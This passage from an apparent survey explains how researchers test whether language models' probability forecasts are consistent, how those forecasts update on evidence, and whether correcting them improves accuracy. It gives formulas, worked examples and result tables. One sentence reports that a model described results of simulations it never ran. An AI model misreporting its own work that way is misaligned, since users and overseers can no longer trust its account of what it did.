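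Potash asked some items in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". Each item i then has three residuals. Rewording noise is their typical variation around the item's own average:

Noise² = (1/n) Σ_i var(r_i1, r_i2, r_i3)

The persistent residual, which measures persistent inconsistency, uses the item averages r̄_i:

Persistent² = (1/n) Σ_i r̄_i² − Noise²/3

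An average of three residuals still contains a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracts it. Without the subtraction, a perfectly consistent but noisy model would appear inconsistent, and when a model is compared before and after steering, added noise would look like added inconsistency. If the result is negative, Potash sets it to zero.

Suppose the first item has residuals of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second has −0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

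1. The item averages are 0.4 and 0.
2. The variances are 0.01 and 0.21, dividing the squared deviations by 2 because there are three values. Their average is 0.11, so the rewording noise is √0.11 = 0.33.
3. The average of the squared item averages is (0.16 + 0)/2 = 0.08.
4. Subtracting 0.11/3 = 0.037 leaves 0.043, and the persistent residual is √0.043 = 0.21.

The second item's residuals average to zero, and all the evidence of persistent inconsistency comes from the first item. A tester who used only the first wording would see residuals of 0.4 for the first item and −0.5 for the second, and would conclude that the second was slightly worse.

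The method can mistake two other problems for inconsistent judgments. Every wording used the same sentence to introduce the hidden fact in the conditional questions, so if the model misunderstood that sentence, the resulting error would count as persistent. Large noise can also produce a persistent residual, because log-odds do not change in proportion to percentages. For example, if direct answers alternate between 10% and 50% while the other answers always imply 30%, both average 30%, but the average residual in log-odds is −0.25.

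### Results for seven models

The items came from four families: news sources, machine faults, tables of counts for cause-and-effect questions, and claims that combine several facts. For the last family, Potash replaced real names with invented ones so that models couldn't answer from memory. Some items gave every number, while others used words such as "usually". The table leaves out the cause-and-effect items. The mean residual is the average absolute value of r in the first wording.

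| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
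| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's and Claude Opus 5.5's direct answers differed from the computed ones by less than 2 percentage points on average, and Claude Haiku 5.5's by 6.1. Because the persistent residual can't be negative, chance tends to push its estimate up when the true value is near zero. An interval that excludes zero is therefore better evidence of a real residual than the estimate is. GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku are the four models with such an interval.

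GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual and almost the same noise, but Gemini's persistent residual is more than twice as large. If these estimates are right and the noise is independent, averaging over 20 wordings would reduce GLM's typical residual from about 0.54 to 0.16, but Gemini's only from 0.57 to 0.30. But the two intervals overlap, so the difference between the models could be due to chance.

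DeepSeek's results show why one average isn't enough. Its median residual was only 0.013, but it was consistently wrong on a few items, so its persistent residual exceeded its mean residual.

Most of the persistent inconsistency varies from item to item, so a fixed correction would not remove it. Gemini's direct answers averaged 0.11 below its computed ones, but the difference had a standard deviation of 0.26 across items. The Bayesian Sampler could also produce this variation, because the size and direction of its error on this rule depend on the probabilities involved. It has more trouble explaining why models err in opposite directions on the same questions, since a pull toward 50% that all models shared would not have that effect. On the combined claims without exact numbers, DeepSeek's direct answers were on average 0.19 too high relative to its other answers, and Gemini's were 0.32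 too low.

Models had little trouble with plain calculations. On the news and machine-fault items that gave every number, no model's mean residual exceeded 0.055. On the combined claims described in words, Gemini's mean residual was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. Vague wording alone doesn't explain the larger residuals, because the same two models had residuals of only 0.08 and 0.11 on machine faults described in words. *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* also finds widespread violations of the law of total probability in frontier models when it rebuilds population estimates from subgroup estimates.

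The cause-and-effect items produced two clear errors of judgment, both on one item about battery charging. Asked what percentage of batteries would keep their capacity if technicians charged them slowly, DeepSeek answered 67.35%, exactly the rate among batteries they had actually charged slowly. Those batteries came disproportionately from the production line that did better with slow charging. DeepSeek's other answers implied 60.5%, which correctly adjusts for this. GLM made the same mistake about fast charging, answering 37.5% when its other answers correctly implied 27.5%.

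### Residuals and errors

Every item has a known correct probability, so Potash could check whether inconsistent answers were also inaccurate. In each model, direct answers with larger residuals tended to have larger errors. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they match exactly, ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error of direct answers with residuals above 0.5 was 2.2 to 4.8 times that of direct answers with residuals of at most 0.1.

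This link is partly arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. Difficulty probably contributes too, because the correlations pool easy calculations with hard items. A user can still treat a large residual as a warning.

Whether to trust the direct or the computed answer depends on the model. When the residual was above 0.5, the computed answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku. Across all items, the computed answer was closer in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model, so replacing direct answers with computed ones would usually not help.

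### Reasoning length and sample size

Longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency. The two most consistent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, but they also differ from the others in developer and training. Comparing items within one model is also confounded, because a hard item can lead to both more reasoning and a larger residual. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of each item. The correlation between reasoning length and residual size ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 across models, and every model's interval included zero. This comparison uses only natural variation in length, so it doesn't rule out an effect from setting a model to reason much longer.

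All of these comparisons use 95 items that every model answered, five of them about cause and effect. The noise and persistence estimates use 83 tests of the law from 57 items, some of which tested it twice. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, with Grok on low, GLM and DeepSeek on high and the rest on medium. The sample is large enough to distinguish the two most consistent models from Gemini, GLM and Haiku on mean residual, but not to rank those three against one another.

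## Testing how probabilities respond to new evidence

The tests described so far compare answers that describe a single state of knowledge. A forecast should also change when new evidence arrives. To test this, researchers ask a model for a probability, add evidence to the prompt and ask again. The simplest check is whether the probability moves in the right direction. A stricter one is whether it moves by the amount implied by the model's own probabilities for the evidence. The strictest is whether the changes could have been predicted from the earlier probabilities. They should not be predictable, because a forecaster who expects to raise a probability later should already have raised it.

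### Direction

*Hearsay or Fact?* tests whether probabilities move in the right direction when evidence is added, using everyday scenes from a dataset called δ-SNLI. Each item has an image caption (the premise), a hypothesis about the scene, and two sentences written by people, one that makes the hypothesis more likely and one that makes it less likely. In the paper's opening example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby weakens that conclusion. Every probability came from a separate call. The study covered 15 model configurations, two on 240 premise–hypothesis pairs and the other 13 on 120.

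The score s averages the movement in the right direction. If the model gives p_0 at first, p_S after the supporting sentence and p_W after the opposing one:

s = [(p_S − p_0) + (p_0 − p_W)] / 2 = (p_S − p_W) / 2

A hypothesis that starts at 60%, rises to 85% with the supporting sentence and falls to 25% with the opposing one scores 30 points, the average of the 25-point rise and the 35-point fall. In every configuration, probabilities moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 points.

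Individual answers were less reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol's answers moved in the right direction for 83% of the sentences, moved in the wrong direction for 9%, and didn't change for the rest. The small OLMo-2 7B's answers moved in the right direction for 55% and in the wrong direction for 16%. Some of the wrong moves may be noise, because OLMo-2's answers differed by 7.7 points on average when the same prompt ran twice. Others may be due to errors in the labels. When the author judged 20 of the sentences without seeing their labels, 17 of the judgments matched the labels.

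The study also presented the evidence as hearsay by replacing the words "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that". This reduced the movement in probabilities by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 configurations and made no clear difference in the other two. It could also make movement in the wrong direction more common, as in Claude Sonnet 5.5, where it rose from 7.9% to 12.5% of the sentences. In OLMo-2, hearsay cut the average effect of supporting sentences from 14.4 to 4.7 points but left that of opposing sentences at about 26.

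Discounting hearsay somewhat is sensible, but the right amount depends on how reliable the source is. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives a formula for a simple case where a source announces a probability q. An observer who thinks the source is right with probability r and uninformative otherwise should answer rq + (1 − r)/2. If the source announces 90%, the answer should be 78% when r is 0.7 and 70% when r is 0.5. Nobody knows how reliable "someone" is, so the data can't show whether the models discounted too much or too little.

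### Answers with no room to move

If a model's first answer is 100%, supporting evidence can't raise it, so a tester will record no update even if the evidence made the model more confident internally. Answers at or near the limits are common. In seven of the configurations in *Hearsay or Fact?*, between 14% and 42% of single-number answers were at most 5% or at least 95%.

Asking for five weighted estimates reduced that share in all 15 configurations, but it often reduced the average movement too. GPT-6.1 Sol's average fell only from 25.3 to 22.8 points, while OLMo-2's fell from 20.0 to 6.3. Many sentences that had left OLMo-2's answer unchanged now moved it, often in the wrong direction.

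A model can also look biased because its starting probability has more room to move in one direction than the other. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) finds that signs of worsening changed models' estimates of patients' risk more than matched signs of improvement did. Because a low risk can rise further than it can fall, the researchers also measured each change relative to the room left in that direction. With strong evidence, worsening still produced the larger relative change in 67% of cases and improvement in 27%.

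Dividing each change in probability by the largest change possible in that direction introduces its own bias. At a risk of 90%, evidence that triples the odds moves the probability 64% of the way to 100%, while evidence that cuts the odds to a third moves it only 17% of the way to 0%. Even a perfect reasoner would therefore seem to overreact to bad news about high-risk patients. The bias runs the other way for low-risk patients, but the study found its largest imbalance toward bad news in that group, so the bias doesn't explain the result.

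A direction test can't show whether updates are too large, because people labeled only which way each sentence should move the probability. Gemini 3.8 Flash moved by 28.3 points at its higher reasoning setting and GPT-OSS-120B by 17.6, but a tester can't tell which was closer to the right amount without a reference for how large the updates should be.

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) tests how models revise their forecasts after news stories by comparing their revisions with those of human forecasters. Giving models all the news since the first forecast, instead of only the latest story, did not consistently help. Models also tended to revise their forecasts when people had left theirs unchanged. But human forecasters can overreact or underreact too, so agreement with them doesn't prove that an update is the right size.

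### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The other option is to use the model's own answers. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

A more convenient form follows in three steps:

1. The same theorem applies to the opposite hypothesis: P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E).
2. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E), which is usually hard to estimate:

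   P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

3. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

   New log-odds = old log-odds + ln [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The ratio in the last line is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a model gives a bill a 30% chance of becoming law. It also gives a 90% chance that a committee approves the bill if it will become law, and a 30% chance if it won't. The likelihood ratio is 3, and its logarithm is 1.10. If the committee approves the bill, the log-odds should rise from −0.85 to 0.25, which is a probability of 56%. A model that answers 43% has moved only about half as far as its earlier answers imply it should.

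### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, built a score from this equation. In one of their items, a speaker mentions a liking for social observers, and the researchers measure how this changes the token probabilities of "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as the speaker's favorite author. For two alternatives c₁ and c₂ and evidence x:

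Expected update = ln [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

Observed update = ln [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − ln [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Comparing two alternatives at a time avoids having to list every possible author. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates across all items.

A correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, whatever the line's steepness or height. It can therefore be perfect when every update is wrong:

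| Expected update | Model that moves half as far | Model that always adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| **Correlation** | 1 | 1 |
| **Slope** | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Intercept** | 0 | 0.5 |

An expected update of 2 should raise a probability of 50% to 88%, but the first model would raise it only to 73%. A tester who reports the coefficient therefore also needs to report the slope and intercept of the line that best predicts observed updates from expected ones. For correct updates, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0.

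Imran and colleagues tested base models on 6,460 comparisons and reported both the correlation and the slope. The table shows the largest model listed for each family. The last column is the slope divided by the correlation, which measures how widely the observed updates were spread relative to the expected ones.

| Model | Correlation | Slope | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion parameters | 0.595 | 0.329 | 0.55 |
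| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.739 | 0.457 | 0.62 |
| Falcon 3, 10 billion | 0.688 | 0.352 | 0.51 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.681 | 0.396 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5, 15 billion | 0.743 | 0.482 | 0.65 |

Larger models generally had higher correlations, but every slope was well below 1. Scatter around the line lowers a slope, just as small updates do, so these slopes don't show that each update was less than half the right size. If Llama's updates had correlated perfectly with the expected ones but kept the same spread, its slope would have been 0.62. The expected updates may also be too large. They come from the token probabilities of whole phrases, which depend on wording as well as meaning, and the slopes were lowest for the least probable phrases. The evidence that these models update too little is therefore weak, and it doesn't cover the probabilities that chat models state in words.

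### Applying the test to stated probabilities

Running the same test on stated probabilities requires asking the model how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. Extreme answers can make the test impossible. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios were infinite, as happens when a model gives the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. Clipping would make the ratios finite, but the chosen limit would then determine the size of the expected update.

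Asking a model directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio also works badly. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that the values were inflated and often had the wrong sign. In its system, the model instead rates how typical the evidence is under each hypothesis, from 0 to 10. The system adds 0.5 to both ratings and takes the logarithm of their ratio. Ratings of 8 and 2 give ln(8.5/2.5) = 1.22, and the largest value any piece of evidence can have is ln(10.5/0.5) = 3.04. Because the ratings aren't probabilities, this method is better suited to making forecasts than to testing them.

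Language models update probabilities much more accurately when they reason. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tested models on invented protein classes. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and everything needed to compute the likelihoods. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities soon diverged from the correct ones. With reasoning, recent open models matched them almost exactly. In a harder version with no simple formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but reported the results of simulations it had never run. Once it could run code, it came close to the right answer.

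Those tasks are mostly calculation. The paper's version of Twenty Questions is closer to the bill example. It checks a model's probabilities for various animals against the model's own likelihoods. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it reasoned.

Because Bayesian updates add in log-odds, the order in which evidence arrives should not affect the final probability, provided each piece means the same thing in either position. This can be tested without knowing the likelihoods. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) did so with simulated trials. When weak evidence of guilt followed strong evidence, the probability of conviction fell sharply, although it should have risen slightly. This happened even when the prompt told models to follow Bayes' theorem. A model that averages the strength of the evidence instead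 of adding it up would make this mistake.

### The martingale property

Before the committee votes, the model in the bill example can calculate what its probability would be after each outcome. It should give approval a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 48%, and approval would raise the bill's chances to 56.25%. Rejection has a probability of 52% and would lower them to 5.8%. The weighted average of the two results is 0.48 × 56.25% + 0.52 × 5.8% = 30%, the same as the current probability.

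This is the expected-evidence rule from the static checks, applied over time. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale. The model's probability can be certain to change, even by a large amount, but the possible rises and falls must cancel out on average.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test this by fitting a straight line across many questions:

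Update = β₀ + β₁ × earlier probability + error

The Martingale Score is the slope β₁, which should be zero. A positive slope means high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1 and no average change at 50%, an 80% probability rises to 83% on average, and a 20% probability falls to 17%. A negative slope means probabilities tend to move toward the middle.

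The slope does not detect a uniform drift. If every probability rises by 5 points on average, the changes are predictable, but the slope is zero. A report of the score should therefore include the average update.

Neither number can replace a calibration test, since a model that always answers 50% never drifts, whether or not it is calibrated. But if we count the outcome as a final revision, to 0% or 100%, a forecaster whose revisions are never predictable is also calibrated. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) develops a calibration test that uses only the revisions.

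He and colleagues applied their score to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and topic had a positive score. The average was 0.037 per reasoning step for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions. When two copies of a model debated forecasts, 12 of 18 scores were negative, but none differed significantly from zero.

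These updates came from the models' own reasoning, not from news. GPT-4o also acted as a judge, reading each step and estimating the model's belief. A model could therefore get a positive score because it writes tentatively at first and firmly at the end. The judge's estimates correlated with those of two human readers, at 0.88 and 0.72, but a firm tone could have influenced the readers too.

### When regression to the mean misleads

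Measurement noise can produce a negative slope even when a model updates perfectly. If the first answer is too high by chance, the second will probably be lower. If the first is too low, the second will probably be higher. The noisy first answer is used both to predict the update and to calculate it, which creates a link between the two. For a perfect updater:

Expected slope = −(noise variance) / (variance of the underlying probabilities + noise variance)

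If the underlying probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, the slope is −100/(400 + 100) = −0.2. The same noise would turn a true slope of +0.1 into −0.12, so entrenchment would look like its opposite.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, confirmed this with a simulated agent that updated perfectly. The usual calculation gave a slope of −0.035. They corrected it by using the belief from one step earlier, whose noise has nothing to do with the noise in the current update:

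Corrected slope = Cov(b_{t+1} − b_t, b_{t−1}) / Cov(b_t, b_{t−1})

Here b_t is the measured belief at step t and Cov is the covariance. The corrected slope was +0.002. A tester with only one update per question can ask for the initial probability twice, using one answer to predict the update and the other to calculate it. Noise still shrinks the resulting slope toward zero but no longer changes its sign.

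Akke and colleagues also compared the movement in beliefs to the reduction in uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event, the expected squared change in a probability p should equal the expected fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). In the bill example, both are 0.064. More movement than this indicates overreaction, but noise also increases movement, so this test needs a correction too.

They applied both tests to five models that were choosing laboratory experiments. Even after the corrections, the models overreacted to new results, most strongly in the first step. He and colleagues found entrenchment, but the models in their study only reasoned further, whereas these models received new data, so the two findings are compatible. Independent noise can't explain the positive scores in the earlier study, because it lowers the slope.

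### Drift without new evidence

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested whether a model's probabilities drift when it learns nothing new. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one text, so that each answer became part of the prompt for the next. The token probabilities, averaged over many such sequences, should have stayed the same from one answer to the next, but they drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling.

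Drawing a few answers in separate calls and putting them in the prompt as "seed" answers reduced the drift. So did fine-tuning the model to make its early probabilities match the average of its later ones. Combining the two worked best. The table shows the effect on Llama's calibration error (ECE) on three question sets.

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question once | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
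| Repeated answers | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.127 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed answer | 0.123 | 0.194 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned, five seed answers | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

Fine-tuning with five seed answers did better than asking once on all three sets, but fine-tuning with one seed answer did worse on two of them. Kim and colleagues conclude that removing drift doesn't guarantee calibration.

They describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which is doubtful. On CommonsenseQA, repeated answers without seeds or fine-tuning were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered once. The instruction to keep answering seems to have changed the task, and accuracy didn't recover once the probabilities settled.

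### Updating over long interactions

Most of these tests involve only a few pieces of evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measured the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient round by round in games where a model has to infer something hidden. In the simplest game, the model repeatedly plays an opponent who is one of two types. Suppose the first type plays A 80% of the time and the second type 40%, and both otherwise play B. Each A should add ln 2 = 0.69 to the model's log-odds that the opponent is the first type, and each B should subtract 1.10. The correct update for a given move is the same size in round 15 as in round 1.

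The researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B for their beliefs and also used probes to estimate those beliefs from the models' activations. In early rounds, the probe estimates followed Bayes' theorem much more closely than the stated beliefs did, but both followed it less closely as the games went on. The coefficient for the probe estimates fell below half its initial value by round 10 in the simple game, and by turn 3 in a poker game and a hidden-identity word game. In Llama's simple games, the slope started at about 1 and then fell below 1, so updates that had been the right size became too small.

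Llama's activations may help explain the decline. In round 15, the opponent's first and most recent moves were easy to recover with a probe, but those in the middle were harder. Part of the decline may also come from measurement, because after many rounds the correct probability is often close to 0% or 100%, where rounding hides changes in stated beliefs and small probe errors become large in log-odds. Either way, a model that handles one piece of evidence correctly may not do so with the tenth, so the test has to be as long as the conversations in which people will use the model.

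## Whether more consistent forecasts are more accurate

Testers can score a model's consistency as soon as it answers, but they can't score the accuracy of a forecast about 2028 until 2028. If more consistent forecasts tend to be more accurate, consistency scores could help people choose between models now. A stronger claim is that making a model more consistent will also make it more accurate. This could be false even if consistency and accuracy are correlated, for example if more capable models do better at both.

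### What a theorem guarantees

A theorem gives the stronger claim some support. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any inconsistent set of probabilities, there is a consistent set that gets a better total score however the events turn out. If a set is already consistent, no other set is guaranteed to score better. The theorem holds for every continuous, strictly proper score, including the Brier and logarithmic scores.

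Suppose a model gives an event 50% and its opposite 70%. Lowering both answers by 10 points makes them consistent, and the total squared error falls by 0.02 either way:

| Answers | Total error if the event happens | Total error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74 | 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |

The guarantee covers only the total error. If the event happens, the squared error on the first question rises from 0.25 to 0.36, so someone who asked only that question gets a worse forecast. Consistent answers can also be very inaccurate. Answers of 1% and 99% are consistent, but their total squared error is 1.96 if the event happens. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%, and whose probabilities are perfectly consistent.

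### Correlations across models

Paleka and colleagues tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They built 15 forecasters from models that are now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and used most of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They left out any forecaster that did worse than always answering 50%, then compared each remaining forecaster's violations with its Brier score. The table gives the correlations for the arbitrage metric. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

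| Check | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks may do best because, unlike the negation check, they catch a forecaster that always answers 50%.

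The individual correlations are imprecise because there are so few forecasters. Even if all 15 had been included and were independent, a correlation of −0.36 would have a 95% interval from about −0.74 to 0.19, so the negative result for negation could easily be due to chance. The correlations also vary with the metric used. For expected evidence on the forecasting-site questions, the correlation was 0.20 with the arbitrage metric and 0.77 with the frequentist one.

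General ability could produce such correlations without any direct link between consistency and accuracy. Error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores on the two sets of questions. The conditional check correlated more strongly than MMLU on both sets, which suggests that it measures something more specific than general knowledge. But it also had the strongest correlation of the ten checks on the forecasting-site questions, and picking the strongest of ten tends to overstate the relationship.

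Newer models show the same link. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested on stock returns, the rank correlation between inconsistency and Brier score was 0.91. The models differed about a hundredfold in inconsistency, but their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so the data could distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models on consistency but only 32 on accuracy.

Part of this correlation is arithmetic. Making Mistral Small 3.2 consistent required changing at least one of its 14 answers by about 20 percentage points on average. By the same geometry as in the example above, this inconsistency must add at least 0.04 to its total squared error, or about 0.003 per question. The difference between the most and least accurate models is 0.019 per question. Memory may also contribute, because several of the models learned from data that postdates the stock returns, and a model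 that remembered the returns would be both consistent and accurate.

A consistency check can't rank models if nearly all of them pass it. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored models on events with several possible outcomes, using one check for mutually exclusive outcomes and another for outcomes that imply each other. Most models did very well on both.

When the answers being compared all come from one model, differences in general ability between models can't explain the results. In Potash's tests, answers with larger residuals had larger errors. Similarly, *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) finds that a model's answer was more likely to be correct when its confidence estimates were more coherent across competing answers. The paper's method has the model write alternatives to its answer, rates each one separately and uses the ratings to normalize the original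 confidence. Hard questions could still cause both inconsistency and error, so these results don't show that removing the inconsistency would improve accuracy.

### Correcting one check at a time

Paleka and colleagues tested that directly with a system called ArbitrageForecaster, which corrects a model's answer in three steps:

1. It writes a related question, such as the opposite of the original.
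2. The model answers both questions in separate calls.
3. The system finds the consistent probabilities that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against those answers, and returns the one for the original question.

For the negation check, this means averaging two estimates of the same probability in log-odds. If the answers are 50% for an event and 60% for its negation, the second answer implies 40% for the event, so the system averages 50% and 40% and returns 44.9%.

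The corrected answers are not automatically consistent, because the system corrects each answer using a different partner question. Suppose a model answers 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The system returns about 55% for the first question and 65% for the second. Applying the correction repeatedly narrows such gaps, but with GPT-4o mini the cost per question rises from about 2 cents for one round with all ten checks, which takes 49 calls, to about $2,500 for four nested rounds.

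The researchers therefore used only a few checks. The table shows average arbitrage scores and Brier scores for GPT-4o mini on news questions, after four rounds of each correction. Lower is better in every column.

| Correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
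| Paraphrase | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation cut negation violations by almost 90%, but it doubled violations of the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. A pull toward 50% could explain much of this. If a model gives 20% to both an event and its opposite, the correction moves both to 50%. Violations increased most on the "but" check and the two conditional checks, the three that always answering 50% would fail.

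The paraphrase and expected-evidence corrections improved the Brier score by 5% to 6%. Both use extra answers, so the gain may come from averaging out noise rather than from consistency. Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy across their experiments.

### Using the reasoning behind the forecasts

When two forecasts conflict, the numbers alone don't show which one to change. In an election example from Yuan and colleagues, the forecasts were 40% for a win by at least 1% and 50% for a win by at least 5%. The smallest change that makes them consistent is to set both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already correct, and the change makes it less accurate.

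Their solution is a second model that reads the reasoning behind every forecast. It works in three stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes questions related to the original: its opposite, the alternatives that complete a partition, and a series of nested thresholds. Together with the original they form a cluster, with about seven questions on average.
2. GPT-5.1 searches the web and forecasts each question separately. It also gives its reasoning, including factors for and against the event.
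3. A supervising model, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads the questions, forecasts and reasoning for the whole cluster, then answers "yes" or "no" to each question. Its token probabilities for the two words give the final forecast, as in the true-or-false method.

The final forecasts are therefore token probabilities, although the forecasts from GPT-5.1 are stated ones.

Fine-tuning minimizes a loss with three parts:

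Loss = 0.33 × Brier + 0.34 × Proximity + 0.33 × Consistency

The Brier part uses only the original questions, whose outcomes are known. The proximity part is the average squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts. The consistency part averages the squared errors in the total probabilities of negation pairs and partitions, together with five times the average size of any changes in probability in the wrong direction between thresholds.

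Suppose GPT-5.1 gives an event 60% and its opposite 50%, and the event happens. Leaving the forecasts unchanged gives a Brier part of 0.16, a proximity part of 0 and a consistency part of 0.01, for a loss of 0.056. Changing them to 65% and 35% gives 0.1225, 0.0125 and 0, for a loss of 0.045. The loss is lower because the improvements in the Brier and consistency parts outweigh the proximity penalty for changing the forecasts.

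The test set contained 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May 10 and July 5, 2026, after the knowledge cutoff of GPT-5.1 and the release of the Qwen model. Of these, 243 came from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets such as economic statistics, and the two groups had equal weight. The researchers limited searches to sources published before each question to keep outcomes out of the search results.

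Averaged over three training runs, the Brier score fell 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Negation errors fell by 89%, partition errors by 90% and threshold violations by 83%. Forecasts improved more on market questions (11.1%) than on dataset questions (7.7%).

Yuan and colleagues also tested simpler methods and versions of their own method with one part removed or replaced. In the table, the partition column includes negation pairs, and negative numbers are improvements over GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

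| Method | Brier score | Partition errors | Threshold violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the consistency part of the loss | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| With ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| With untrained GPT-5.1 as the supervising model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
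| Average of ten forecasts, no supervising model | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest change that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Only the full method greatly improved both accuracy and consistency, but the gain in accuracy doesn't seem to come from the gain in consistency. Removing the consistency term from the loss left the Brier score almost unchanged, as did replacing the related questions with repeated forecasts of the same question. Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain in accuracy but kept nearly all of the gain in consistency. The two methods that made forecasts perfectly consistent barely improved accuracy or reduced it.

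Simple averaging also explains some of the improvement. The average of ten forecasts was not significantly less accurate than the full method, although it was much less consistent.

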